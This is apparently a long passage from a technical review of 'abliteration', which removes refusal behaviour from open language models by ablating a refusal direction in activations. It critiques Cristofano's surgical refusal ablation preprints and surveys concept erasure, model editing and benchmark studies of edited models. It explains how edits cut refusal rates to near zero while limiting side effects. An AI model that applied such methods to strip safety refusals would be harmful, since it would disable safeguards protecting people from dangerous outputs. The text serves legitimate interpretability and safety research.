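Ridge regression never removes an overlap completely. For a single capability direction of length |c|, it removes the fraction |c|²/(|c|² + λ), which is one half when the length and the penalty λ are both 1. In the two-number example, the raw vector (0.96, 0.28) becomes (0.96, 0.14), whose cosine with the maths axis is still 0.14. Ablating this vector would turn the maths activation (0, 10) into (−1.43, 9.79).

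The same penalty would leave only about 1% of the overlap if the capability direction had a length of 10. Cristofano gives neither the size of the penalty nor the lengths of his directions, so his equations are not enough to work out how close the cleaned vector came to being at right angles to the capability directions.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how far the refusal vector moved. In the 2B Qwen model, a regression on Cristofano's directions initially explained about 3.5% of the vector's variance. If that is a share of its squared length, the cosine between the raw and cleaned vectors is at least √0.965, or 0.98, which is an angle of no more than about 11 degrees. The 3.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the cosine of about −0.22 that he reports between the raw vector and the logic direction, because that overlap alone should account for 4.8% of the squared length. The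 regression's penalty could explain the difference, or the two numbers could come from different layers.

The method assumes that whatever the listed directions do not explain is refusal, and here that was more than 96% of the vector. A difference in topic that is not on the list therefore stays in the cleaned vector. Cristofano acknowledges that his list may miss some confounds.

### If refusal really does point towards maths

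For a single capability, Cristofano writes the raw vector as r = s + a·c, where s is the refusal part and c is the capability direction. The researcher can estimate r and c but doesn't know a or s, and any value of a satisfies the equation with a suitable s. In the two-number example, a = 0 gives s = (0.96, 0.28), a = 0.28 gives (0.96, 0) and a = 0.5 gives (0.96, −0.22). Regression without a penalty gives the shortest s, which is always at right angles to c. Treating this s as refusal assumes that the model represents refusal at right angles to the capability, and the equation is not evidence that it does.

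Two models can yield the same raw vector, (0.96, 0.28), for different reasons. In the first, refusal lies along (1, 0), and the maths component appears because more of the harmful prompts happened to involve numbers. In the second, refusal lies along (0.96, 0.28) itself, perhaps because deciding whether to refuse uses some of the same mechanisms as solving a maths problem. The researcher obtains the same r, c and cleaned vector from both models, and so cannot tell from these whether the subtraction has removed contamination, as in the first model, or part of the refusal signal, as in the second.

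The part that cleaning removes from the refusal vector may hardly matter when refusal and maths overlap little. In the second model, a refusal of strength 10 produces the activation (9.6, 2.8). Ablating the cleaned vector (1, 0) leaves (0, 2.8). If later layers read refusal along (0.96, 0.28), the signal falls from 10 to 0.28 × 2.8, or 0.78, a drop of 92%. The share that survives is the square of the cosine between refusal and maths, so it is 8% for a cosine of 0.28 but 64% for 0.8.

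With overlaps of the size Cristofano reports, a cleaned vector could suppress refusal in both kinds of model, so a low refusal rate after the edit is not evidence that the subtracted part was contamination. A near-zero cosine between the cleaned vector and the maths direction isn't evidence either, because the regression is designed to produce it. Ablating the subtracted part alone would be more informative. If the model then refuses less, that part was probably helping to produce refusals.

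Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more broadly, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, that we can never identify a single vector as the representation of a concept from a model's behaviour. They use a linear approximation in which a small change v to an activation changes the output by Jv, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v makes no difference to the output, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The proof treats these directions as the same for every prompt, but J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one answer may well affect another.

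They steered an 8B Llama and a 3B Qwen model towards traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and they counted changes below 0.2 as negligible. But the random vectors had length 1, so if the steering vectors were much longer, the additions would have been too small to matter whatever their direction.

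Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference of means with the direction of greatest variation in the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. They regard the sentiment vectors in Llama, which had the cosine of −0.54, as their most striking case. But two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects, so a simpler explanation is that neither changed sentiment much. The experiments therefore only weakly support the claim that behaviour can never identify a vector. The narrower point about refusal follows from the algebra and does not depend on these experiments.

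### The theoretical argument for protecting capabilities

In an appendix, Cristofano argues that a cleaned vector should leave capabilities intact. Suppose an edit changes the model's parameters by a small amount γ against a direction v. To a first approximation, the loss on a capability such as maths changes by

−γ (v · g)

where g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter. If v is at right angles to g, the loss does not change. Cristofano then assumes that the main components of g lie in the span of the capability directions, meaning that some weighted sum of those directions reproduces them. A vector at right angles to all the capability directions is then also at right angles to g, and the edit does no harm.

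The second step has a gap. The gradient in the formula has one entry per parameter, about two billion in the smallest model, while the refusal and capability directions are activation vectors with a few thousand entries each. One cannot multiply the gradient by either kind of direction, and the appendix gives no argument linking them.

Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, connects a layer's parameters to its activations. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows that, for a single linear layer, the gradient with respect to the weights always lies in the span of the layer's inputs. But for maths examples, this is the span of all the inputs, which is a much larger space than the one direction between two averages.

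The argument is easier to repair by leaving parameters out. Ablating a unit vector v moves an activation x by −v(v · x). If h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the loss changes by approximately

−(v · x)(v · h)

This is zero if v is at right angles either to the activation or to the gradient. Neither follows from cleaning.

The argument about the gradient requires that the directions to which later layers are sensitive lie in the span of the capability directions. But each capability direction is a difference of means, which shows only where maths prompts, for example, differ from other prompts on average, and later layers may rely heavily on directions in which the two sets do not differ. For the activation, Cristofano assumes in the appendix that the relevant output lies in the same span. Real activations also contain a large part that all prompts share, which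 cancels out when the means are subtracted. A vector can be at right angles to every capability direction and still overlap with this shared part, in which case ablating it shifts the activations on maths prompts too.

The approximation behind the guarantee holds only for small changes, and removing a whole component of an activation may not be a small change. The appendix also treats exact right angles as an idealised limit, and the ridge penalty keeps the method from reaching it. Even where the raw vector overlaps with the gradient, v · g can be positive or negative, so ablation could lower the loss instead of raising it. The appendix gives a reason to expect less damage from a cleaned vector if a few directions capture most of what a capability depends on, which experiments would need to test.

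### Concept erasure

Cristofano adapts an idea from concept erasure, which aims to delete a feature from a model's activations. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. Several projections in a row are not generally equivalent to a single projection, which is the problem with removing the maths and code directions one after the other. INLP avoids this problem because each new classifier's direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.

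After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can use non-linear patterns, still reached 85.0%. Cleaning a refusal vector has a similar limit, because a list of linear maths directions does not capture maths information that a model stores in a non-linear form.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a feature better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Removing a single direction is therefore enough to linearly erase a feature with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes.

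Ablating the raw refusal vector makes the harmful and harmless averages equal, so by the theorem, linear classifiers can no longer separate the two sets at that point in the model. Cleaning the vector first gives up this guarantee, because ablation then removes only part of the difference between the averages. In the two-number example, ablating the cleaned vector reduces the difference from (0.96, 0.28) to (0, 0.28). Harmful and harmless prompts remain distinguishable along the maths axis, and Cristofano's method depends on the model not using that difference to decide whether to refuse.

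How an edit removes a direction also matters. Directional ablation is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest point with no component along the vector. The LEACE method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects them, and then undoes the rescaling. LEACE changes the activations less on average than any other edit of this kind that erases the feature.

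The difference can be large. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several models. Before erasure, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text, where lower means better prediction. This rose to 1.73 bits with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that neither adjusts for correlations nor corrects for the average activation. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods erased the same linear information, so the older one's extra damage came from how it erased that information. Like the offset, this could explain damage after plain ablation even if the refusal vector contains no maths.

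*MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing along a difference of means is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. LEACE may still not suit refusal, because Marshall and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it controlled refusal no better than their own correction and was often harmful.

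Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address the conflict between erasing one feature and keeping another. For example, removing gender from a program that screens job applications can also remove information about professions. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the group averages for the unwanted feature while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task. They prove that this preservation makes no difference if one retrains the final linear classifier without restrictions, because any two projections that erase the same directions then lead to the same predictions. It matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as in refusal ablation. Full erasure and protection are compatible as long as the two directions are not identical, but the researcher has to decide in advance which of the shared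 features belong to the task.

### Protecting activations directly

Cristofano presents his method as an extension of AlphaEdit, which changes individual facts that a model has stored. A layer holds a fact as a link between an input vector, the key, and the output that its weight matrix W produces from it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, estimated the keys to preserve from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They then restricted each edit Δ so that it gives zero on every one of those keys k:

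(W + Δ)k = Wk

The output for a preserved fact therefore stays the same, however large the edit is. In practice almost every direction is used at least a little, so the method treats directions whose use is below a small threshold as free, which makes the protection approximate.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new fact in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for an earlier method without the restriction. The restriction only partly protected related facts that should have stayed the same. The model's score on these fell from 89.5 to 67.9, compared with 51.6 under the earlier method. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores. They found that performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and called the protection "bounded rather than unconditional".

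AlphaEdit's guarantee covers 100,000 measured inputs. Surgical refusal ablation replaces them with a short list of differences between averages, which is easier to interpret but covers far less. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) stay closer to AlphaEdit in *AlphaSteer*, a method for strengthening refusals. They learn a matrix that turns each activation into a steering vector, and they constrain it to give nearly zero for a large sample of harmless activations. Steering pushes the activations from harmful prompts towards refusal and barely changes those from harmless ones. They describe as largely heuristic the earlier methods that subtract unwanted components from the refusal vector.

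Protecting more directions leaves fewer for the edit. If the protected directions spanned the whole space, the cleaned vector would be zero. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that projection methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Young raises the same concern about refusal, noting that a restriction like AlphaEdit's may block the edit itself if harmful and harmless prompts share directions.

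Another variant protects a single vector, the average activation on harmless prompts. This addresses the shared part that capability directions miss. With h as the harmless average, the formula is

r_clean = r − h(h · r)/|h|²

In the earlier example, the harmful average was (4, 5) and the harmless average was (1, 1), so r was (3, 4). The formula turns r into (−0.5, 0.5). Ablating this new vector leaves the harmless average at (1, 1), as intended, but moves the harmful average only to (4.5, 4.5), still far from the harmless one. The correction by Marshall and colleagues keeps r unchanged and brings both averages to (1, 1).

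The example is extreme because r and h have a cosine of 0.99, so the projection removes nearly the whole vector. If the cosine were small, it would remove little. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses a similar projection in a defence that removes backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The method takes the average activation on answers that refuse harmful prompts, subtracts the average on answers that comply with them, and makes the difference perpendicular to the midpoint of the two averages. Both averages come from harmful prompts, so the harmfulness of the request largely cancels out before the projection.

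## What did the surgical refusal ablation study find?

Cristofano, an independent researcher, released his preprint in January 2026. He tested five open chat models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B and 8B parameters), from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two sizes of Ministral (3B and 14B), from the French company Mistral. He compared each original model with two edited versions, one made using the raw refusal vector, an edit he calls standard ablation, and the other made using his own method.

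Surgical refusal ablation changed the models' predictions on ordinary text far less than standard ablation did. But the experiments do not show that cleaning the refusal vector caused this difference, and they do not measure the uncleaned vector's effect on maths or code.

### Overlaps with logic and coding

Cristofano gives exact overlaps for only one model. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the raw refusal vector had a cosine of about −0.22 with the logic direction and +0.18 with the coding direction. These signs would fit a harmful prompt set with more requests for programs and fewer logic puzzles than the harmless set, but he does not report how many of each the sets contained.

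Each capability direction comes from only about 10–15 prompts on each side. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that directions from so few prompts can be badly wrong. Frank studied how language models censor topics that are politically sensitive in China, and compared a direction for political sensitivity with one for refusing harmful requests. When the refusal direction was estimated from 120 pairs of prompts instead of eight, the cosine between the two directions fell from 0.83 to 0.06 in a 9B model from the Yi family, and rose from −0.11 to 0.93 at an early point in GLM-4 9B. Frank recommends at least 60–90 pairs for such comparisons.

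The choice of prompts seems to matter as well as their number. In Qwen3-8B, Frank's original eight pairs gave cosines of up to 0.45, while the larger set gave at most 0.06. When he repeatedly drew eight random pairs from the larger set, the 95% interval for the cosine was only 0.14 wide, so the topics of the original eight were probably unrepresentative. The high cosine in GLM-4 also fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. Cristofano's overlaps could likewise be much smaller or larger with different logic and coding prompts.

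Cristofano also broke the 2B model's raw vector down into the concepts on his list. Deception had the largest weight (6.42), followed by privacy (2.95). As the edit progressed, the weight for deception fell to 0.40, and uncertainty about what is true then had the largest weight (2.01). He takes this to mean that the model moved from "I cannot allow this" to "I do not know this". But the concepts explained only about 3.5% of the vector's variance at the start and 0.4% at the end, and he quotes no answers from the model that would support his interpretation.

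### Drift on ordinary text

Cristofano measured side effects on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the change in perplexity and the first-token KL divergence from the original model.

| Model | Original perplexity | Change, standard | Change, his method | KL, standard | KL, his method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 7.266 | +1.568 | +0.028 | 0.622 | 0.018 |
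| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.406 | +0.431 | −0.024 | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.674 | +0.658 | +0.004 | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral 3B | 20.73 | +0.050 | +0.060 | 0.097 | 0.018 |
| Ministral 14B | 14.18 | +1.000 | +0.040 | 0.723 | 0.026 |

The original models refused 83–96% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 0–2% after his edit and 0–42% after standard ablation.

The KL divergence was lower with Cristofano's method in all five models, by a factor of about 5 in Ministral 3B and 84 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The perplexity results are similar except in Ministral 3B, where perplexity rose slightly more with the cleaned vector. Both rises were below 0.3%, so the raw vector did very little measurable harm to that model. If raw vectors generally damage models because they contain capabilities, Ministral 3B's raw vector should have been unusually clean, but Cristofano does not report its overlaps.

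The two measures disagree about which model standard ablation damaged most. Qwen3-VL-4B had by far the highest KL divergence, yet its perplexity rose by only 7%, compared with 22% in the 2B model. Both figures can be correct, because Cristofano's version of the KL divergence reacts strongly when the edited model favours tokens that the original considered almost impossible. Suppose the edited model gives a probability of 10% to a token that the original gave one in a billion, and scales all its other probabilities down by a tenth. The divergence is then

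0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000000001) = 1.75

but perplexity on real text would rise by only about 11%. The 4B model's 2.088, which the preprint presents as its most striking result, may therefore reflect a small share of probability on very unlikely tokens. A few unusual passages could also have raised the average. Cristofano does not say how many passages he used or how much the results varied between them.

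There are also problems with the refusal rates. Cristofano gives 112 as an example of the number of harmful prompts used both to compute the raw vector and to test the edited models, but he does not say that the two sets were separate. If he tested the models on the same prompts he used to compute the vector, the rates could be lower than on new prompts. Some of the percentages are impossible with 112 prompts. The 2B model's original refusal rate was 83.3%, but 93 refusals out of 112 would be 83.0% and 94 would be 83.9%. The number of prompts must therefore have varied, and the preprint does not explain how.

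### Perplexity on maths and code

For maths, Cristofano used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). For code, he used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python tasks from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Both benchmarks normally measure how many problems a model solves. Cristofano instead measured the model's perplexity on their text, arguing that accuracy can hide gradual damage until a model suddenly collapses.

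| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, change | MBPP, original | MBPP, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 5.8317 | +0.0439 | 9.2615 | −0.2403 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0319 | +0.0372 | 13.8044 | −0.2597 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.7547 | −0.1754 | 12.1659 | −0.2965 |
| Ministral 3B | 16.8703 | −0.7698 | 21.4542 | −1.0791 |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3767 | −0.2704 | 11.4911 | −0.3506 |

Cristofano reports maths and code perplexity only for his own method, not for standard ablation, so we cannot tell whether the cleaned vector did better than the raw one. This is the most serious gap in the preprint, because its central claim is that the raw vector damages these abilities. The evidence for that claim is the overlaps in the 2B model and the drift on Wikipedia text. In Ministral 3B, standard ablation hardly changed perplexity on WikiText, so there may have been no damage for cleaning to prevent.

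The test measured perplexity over the whole text, so predicting a child's name in a word problem counted as much as predicting the final answer. The models were not asked to solve problems or write programs, whereas Austin and colleagues ran each program a model wrote and checked whether it passed three tests.

Perplexity fell in eight of the ten comparisons, and Cristofano concludes that his method preserved and often improved the models' fit to maths and code. However, an edit that did not affect maths and code would have left these figures unchanged. In Ministral 3B, perplexity fell by 4.6% on GSM8K and 5.0% on MBPP, but rose by only 0.3% on WikiText. The edit therefore changed the model's predictions on maths and code much more than on ordinary text, even though Cristofano had subtracted the maths and coding directions from the vector it used.

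It is unclear why the fit improved. Training a model as a chat assistant may make it worse at predicting text outside conversations, and the edit may have undone some of this. If so, the lower perplexity would not mean that the model had become better at maths or programming.

The description of the code test also contains an error. Cristofano says he used 1,000 examples from the MBPP test set, but Austin and colleagues' full dataset has only 974 problems, 500 of them in the test set. He may have used the full dataset and rounded the number, or included some problems twice. The error would not explain the falls in perplexity if he tested both versions of each model on the same text, but nobody can reproduce the test from his description.

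### A second preprint with solved problems

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), a preprint from later the same month, did report scores on solved problems. Cristofano tested whether a refusal vector from one model works in another. He expressed a cleaned vector from the first model as a weighted sum of concept directions, then rebuilt it in the second model from that model's own directions for the same concepts. As a safeguard, he also kept the edit away from the directions on which the second model's weights act most strongly.

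With the safeguard, scores changed little across eight pairs of models. Changes ranged from −1.2 to +0.3 points on GSM8K and from −0.3 to +0.1 on MBPP. Cleaning alone, without the safeguard, did not protect maths in the one pair with reported figures. The GSM8K score fell by 24.1 points, from 56.4, and perplexity rose by 1.02. Editing the same model with a random vector lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

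This is weaker evidence against the first preprint than it may seem, because the transfer could have caused the damage. A vector at right angles to the maths direction in the first model may overlap with the maths direction when rebuilt in the second, because the angles between concept directions differ between the two models. The second model was a 3B Ministral, apparently the same one used in the first preprint. In that preprint, the model's own raw vector raised perplexity by only 0.050, about a twentieth of the rise from the transferred cleaned vector.

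The confidence intervals in the second preprint also look too narrow. For example, Cristofano reports an MBPP score of 61.8%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.4 points. Even if he had used all 974 problems, chance variation alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 3 points:

1.96 × √(0.618 × 0.382 / 974) = 0.031

The reported interval might describe something else, such as the change between the original and edited models. In that case, the edit must have changed the outcome on only a few problems.

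The two preprints are hard to reconcile on what refusal consists of. In the first, Cristofano's concepts explained about 3.5% of the raw vector, and the cleaned vector kept nearly all the rest. In the second, he rebuilt the vector from concepts alone and still cut refusals by 81 percentage points in the pair above. If the concepts again explained only 3.5% of the raw vector, the rebuilt vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.19 (√0.035) with the original. Most of the raw vector's length would then be unnecessary for suppressing refusal, so what survived cleaning in the first preprint could not be pure refusal. The concepts may have explained much more in the second preprint, where the list includes several ideas very close to refusal and each direction comes from 50 prompts on each side, but Cristofano does not report how much they explained.

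### Can a small turn cause a large drop in drift?

In the 2B model, Cristofano's method gave a KL divergence 34 times lower than standard ablation did. But cleaning barely changed the vector. Its overlap of 0.22 with logic implies that cleaning rotated it by about 13 degrees, and the fit of his regression implies about 11. The true rotation may have been smaller, because the fit seems to include the concepts close to refusal, which he does not subtract.

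A small change in the vector's direction could have a large effect if activations on ordinary text have a very large component along the part that cleaning removed. For small edits, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the activation, so a 34-fold difference in divergence would require the raw vector to change activations about 5.8 times (√34) as much as the cleaned one.

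Suppose an activation extends 1 unit along the cleaned vector. The raw vector is about 0.98 times the cleaned vector plus 0.22 times the removed direction. For the activation to extend 5.8 units along the raw vector, it would have to extend about 22 units along the removed direction:

0.98 × 1 + 0.22 × 22 = 5.8

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a ratio of 22 is possible. A lower ratio would be enough if the later layers are more sensitive to changes along the removed direction. The calculation is rough because a divergence of 0.622 is not very small and the edit affects the model in more than one place.

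Even if this explanation is correct, the removed direction need not represent logic. Marshall and colleagues showed that ablation can do damage when ordinary activations have a large constant component along the refusal vector. Cleaning the vector might have helped by reducing its overlap with that component. Measuring how far activations on WikiText extend along the raw vector, the cleaned vector and the difference between them would test this, but Cristofano does not report these measurements.

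Alternatively, the two edits may have differed in more than the vector. Cristofano's full method also sets the strength of the edit and revises the vector, and he does not say whether standard ablation did the same. By the same rough rule, if standard ablation changed the activations 5.8 times as much for reasons other than cleaning, that would account for the whole 34-fold difference.

The weak performance of standard ablation makes this second explanation plausible. In Qwen3-VL-8B, standard ablation caused a KL divergence of 1.337, but the edited model still refused 42% of the harmful prompts. Cristofano suggests that larger models represent refusal more abstractly, so a raw vector captures mostly style. However, Arditi and colleagues suppressed most refusals with raw vectors in models as large as Qwen 72B, with only small losses on most benchmarks.

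They compared many candidate vectors and discarded those with large side effects, whereas Cristofano describes no such selection for standard ablation. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), which follows their approach, rejects any vector whose removal causes a KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless prompts. Four of Cristofano's five standard edits exceeded that level on WikiText. The texts differ, so the threshold does not carry over exactly, but he probably compared a full method with a poorly chosen raw vector. Choosing a better raw vector might have produced some of the improvement he attributes to cleaning.

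### The missing control

Cristofano reports no experiment in which only the vector changed. Such an experiment would edit the same model twice, in the same places and with the same strength, once with the raw vector and once with the cleaned one, and compare drift and solved problems. The two edits would also have to produce similar refusal rates, because an edit that suppresses less refusal may do less damage whichever vector it uses.

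A further control would subtract random directions from the raw vector, turning it by the same angle as cleaning does. Cristofano's explanation would be much stronger if subtracting logic, coding and the other listed directions reduced drift but subtracting random ones did not. An equal reduction would mean that the choice of capability directions did not matter. No independent replication of his study seems to have appeared by October 2026.

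Frank's study comes closest to the missing comparison. He also cleaned his vectors with a ridge regression on capability directions. He credits this step to 2025 work by García-Ferrero and colleagues and does not cite Cristofano. In a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, he tested both the raw and the cleaned vector for political sensitivity, and the refusal rates were identical at every layer he tested. Frank concludes that cleaning was unnecessary for this model.

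However, that result is weak evidence for or against Cristofano's claim. Frank compared only refusal rates, while the claim is about damage to other abilities. His raw vectors overlapped with the capability directions by only about 7%, so cleaning had little to remove. There may also have been few refusals to suppress. In a later test, the same model originally refused only two of 48 political prompts, so any two vectors that suppressed both refusals would have scored equally well.

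Frank also found that ablating a cleaned vector can still cause factual errors. In Qwen3-8B, he ablated the political vector after subtracting directions for maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. The model stopped refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but often described a different event, such as Pearl Harbor. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date. Some of the 96 came from edits strong enough to make the text incoherent, so milder edits would probably produce lower error rates. In GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, the same kind of edit produced no answers about the wrong event.

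Frank concludes that, in Qwen3-8B, the political vector also carried factual knowledge about the events. His list of protected abilities did not include historical knowledge, so the regression could not remove that knowledge from the vector. Cristofano's hand-picked list carries the same risk. Cristofano acknowledges that his refusal rates depend on a limited set of prompts and on the definition of refusal, and that perplexity and first-token KL divergence cannot replace tests of what the edited models can do.

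## Do maths, code and reasoning survive when they are tested directly?

Cristofano measured perplexity on maths and code but did not test whether his edited models could solve problems. Other researchers have removed refusal from several dozen models and tested them on problems. Most of these models scored nearly as well as before on grade-school maths and short programming tasks. A few scored much lower, and models that reason at length usually did worse on hard problems. None of the edits used Cristofano's method, so the results show how much removing refusal can harm performance, but not whether a cleaned vector would reduce that harm.

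### Three edits of the same models

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared several ways of removing refusal, an edit popularly called "abliteration". He tested three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, before and after three edits. Two of the edits were single-pass, meaning they estimated refusal once and removed it. The third was search-based, meaning a program tried many versions of the edit to find one with few refusals and a low first-token KL divergence. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

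| Model | Original | First single-pass edit | Second single-pass edit | Search-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 43.59 | 44.35 | 40.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 47.61 | 48.29 | 48.37 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.89 | 72.40 | 70.51 | 52.08 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is how much it would typically vary if Young had drawn a different set of similar problems. The 1.51-point gain in Yi after one single-pass edit is therefore probably noise. The 18.81-point fall after the search-based edit is far too large to be noise, and amounts to a net loss of about 250 correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems.

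The damage to Yi's maths must have depended on the edit as well as on the model, because Yi had both the largest gain and the largest loss in the study. Young suggests that the mechanisms for refusal and maths may overlap, but if that overlap were a fixed property of Yi, every edit that removed its refusals should have damaged its maths to a similar degree. Cristofano's account allows for the difference between edits, because one estimate of the refusal vector may contain more maths than another. The search-based edit may also have changed the model more.

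Young reports refusal rates only for the search-based edits, which weakens the argument against a fixed overlap. After those edits, Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful prompts. If the single-pass edits left many more refusals in place, they may have spared maths because they removed less. Young recommends that future work compare methods at matched refusal rates.

The scoring could also have exaggerated the loss, because it marked a correct answer wrong if the model did not write it in the expected form. Yi lost only about 1.5 points each on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Both tests are multiple-choice, so a model cannot lose points by laying out its answer differently. The edit may therefore have damaged multi-step calculation in particular, or it may have changed how Yi presented its results. Reading a sample of the failed solutions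 would show which.

### Do some model families suffer more?

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) studied Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. They first removed the models' refusals so that existing safety training would not hide the effect of self-criticism, then checked for side effects. The table shows scores on three of their tests before and after the edit.

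| Model | MMLU | GSM8K, shortened | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 → 68.1 | 75.0 → 74.9 | 60.2 → 59.4 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 55.7 → 55.7 | 65.9 → 62.9 | 56.8 → 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 → 71.2 | 84.2 → 85.4 | 73.7 → 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2 → 70.6 | 83.7 → 74.5 | 73.7 → 53.7 |

They conclude that the edit had little effect on the two Llama-based models and a larger one on Gemma and Qwen. The evidence for maths is thin because the shortened GSM8K has only about 100 problems, which gives each score a standard error of roughly four points. Even Qwen's loss of 9.2 points could be partly chance. Qwen's loss of 3.6 points on MMLU is more reliable, because that test is much longer and had a standard error of only about 0.4 points in Young's runs. Arditi and colleagues had also found their clearest losses in an earlier 7B Qwen model.

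Model family alone does not explain these losses, however. In 2026, Young edited the same Qwen2.5 7B in five ways, and its GSM8K score changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points from its original 85.8. So this model, like Yi, lost maths ability after one edit and kept it after others.

The moral-judgement test shows how hard it can be to interpret a lower score. Qwen's score fell by 20 points, almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Chacón Menke and Tan checked individual answers and found that the edited model nearly always said "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. Yet it could still identify most harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. The edit had changed how the model answered a certain kind of question, but much of its knowledge remained. A lower score on a maths or code test could likewise come from a change in how the model answers.

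### Forty-two edited models

Young's 2026 study is the largest set of direct tests. He started from ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, and produced 42 edited versions. All the edits were search-based, with an upper limit on first-token KL divergence. He then ran five tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning
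- GSM8K
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- MBPP, the Python tasks for which Cristofano reported perplexity

The table summarises the changes in Young's scores across the 42 edited models, in percentage points.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
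| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 |

Each edited model's average score over the five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Young regards differences of one or two points as noise.

Grade-school maths survived well. The GSM8K score moved by more than two points in only two of the 42 models. But the test was easy for the ten original models, which solved between 85% and 97% of the problems, and a model may lose some mathematical ability and still solve easy problems. In the 2025 study, where Yi lost so much, the original models solved only 45–71%.

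Code scores fell more often. MBPP scores fell in 32 of the 42 models, most of them by less than two points. The largest loss was in OLMo-2 32B, which fell from 44.0% to 30.8% after one edit but did not change after another. Gemma 4 31B lost 8.4 points after one edit and 1.4 after another. HumanEval is less precise because it has so few tasks. Its largest loss, 6.7 points, amounts to 11 tasks.

Comparisons that share an original model can also mislead. In Olmo-3.1 32B, HumanEval scores rose by between 1.2 and 4.9 points after each of the four edits, but Young compared all four versions with the same single run of the original, so the gains are not independent. If the original happened to score low in that run, every edited version would seem to have improved. An unusually high score could likewise make every version seem to have got worse.

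Young made four further edits to control for differences in architecture, and two of them gave the worst results in the study. In Gemma 4 31B, the control edit lowered HumanEval by 53.0 points, MBPP by 33.6 and the average over the five tests by 21.4. The drop in the average implies that the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, changed by less than a point, so testing the model only on grade-school maths would have missed the damage. In OLMo-2 32B, the control edit lowered MBPP by 19.2 points and the average by 8.1.

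An edit can evidently affect maths and code differently, so protecting one may do little for the other. This matters for Cristofano's method, which protects a list of abilities.

None of Young's runs tested that method. His nearest comparison is between two groups of ten edits, each with one edit per original model. The first group used a plain difference of means. The second used a vector made perpendicular to the average harmless activation, the single-vector protection described earlier. By his published scores, the five-test average fell by 0.4 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second, which is not a meaningful difference. But the groups also differed in another technical respect and left very different amounts of refusal. The plain vector also did so little damage that the second group had almost no room to improve on it.

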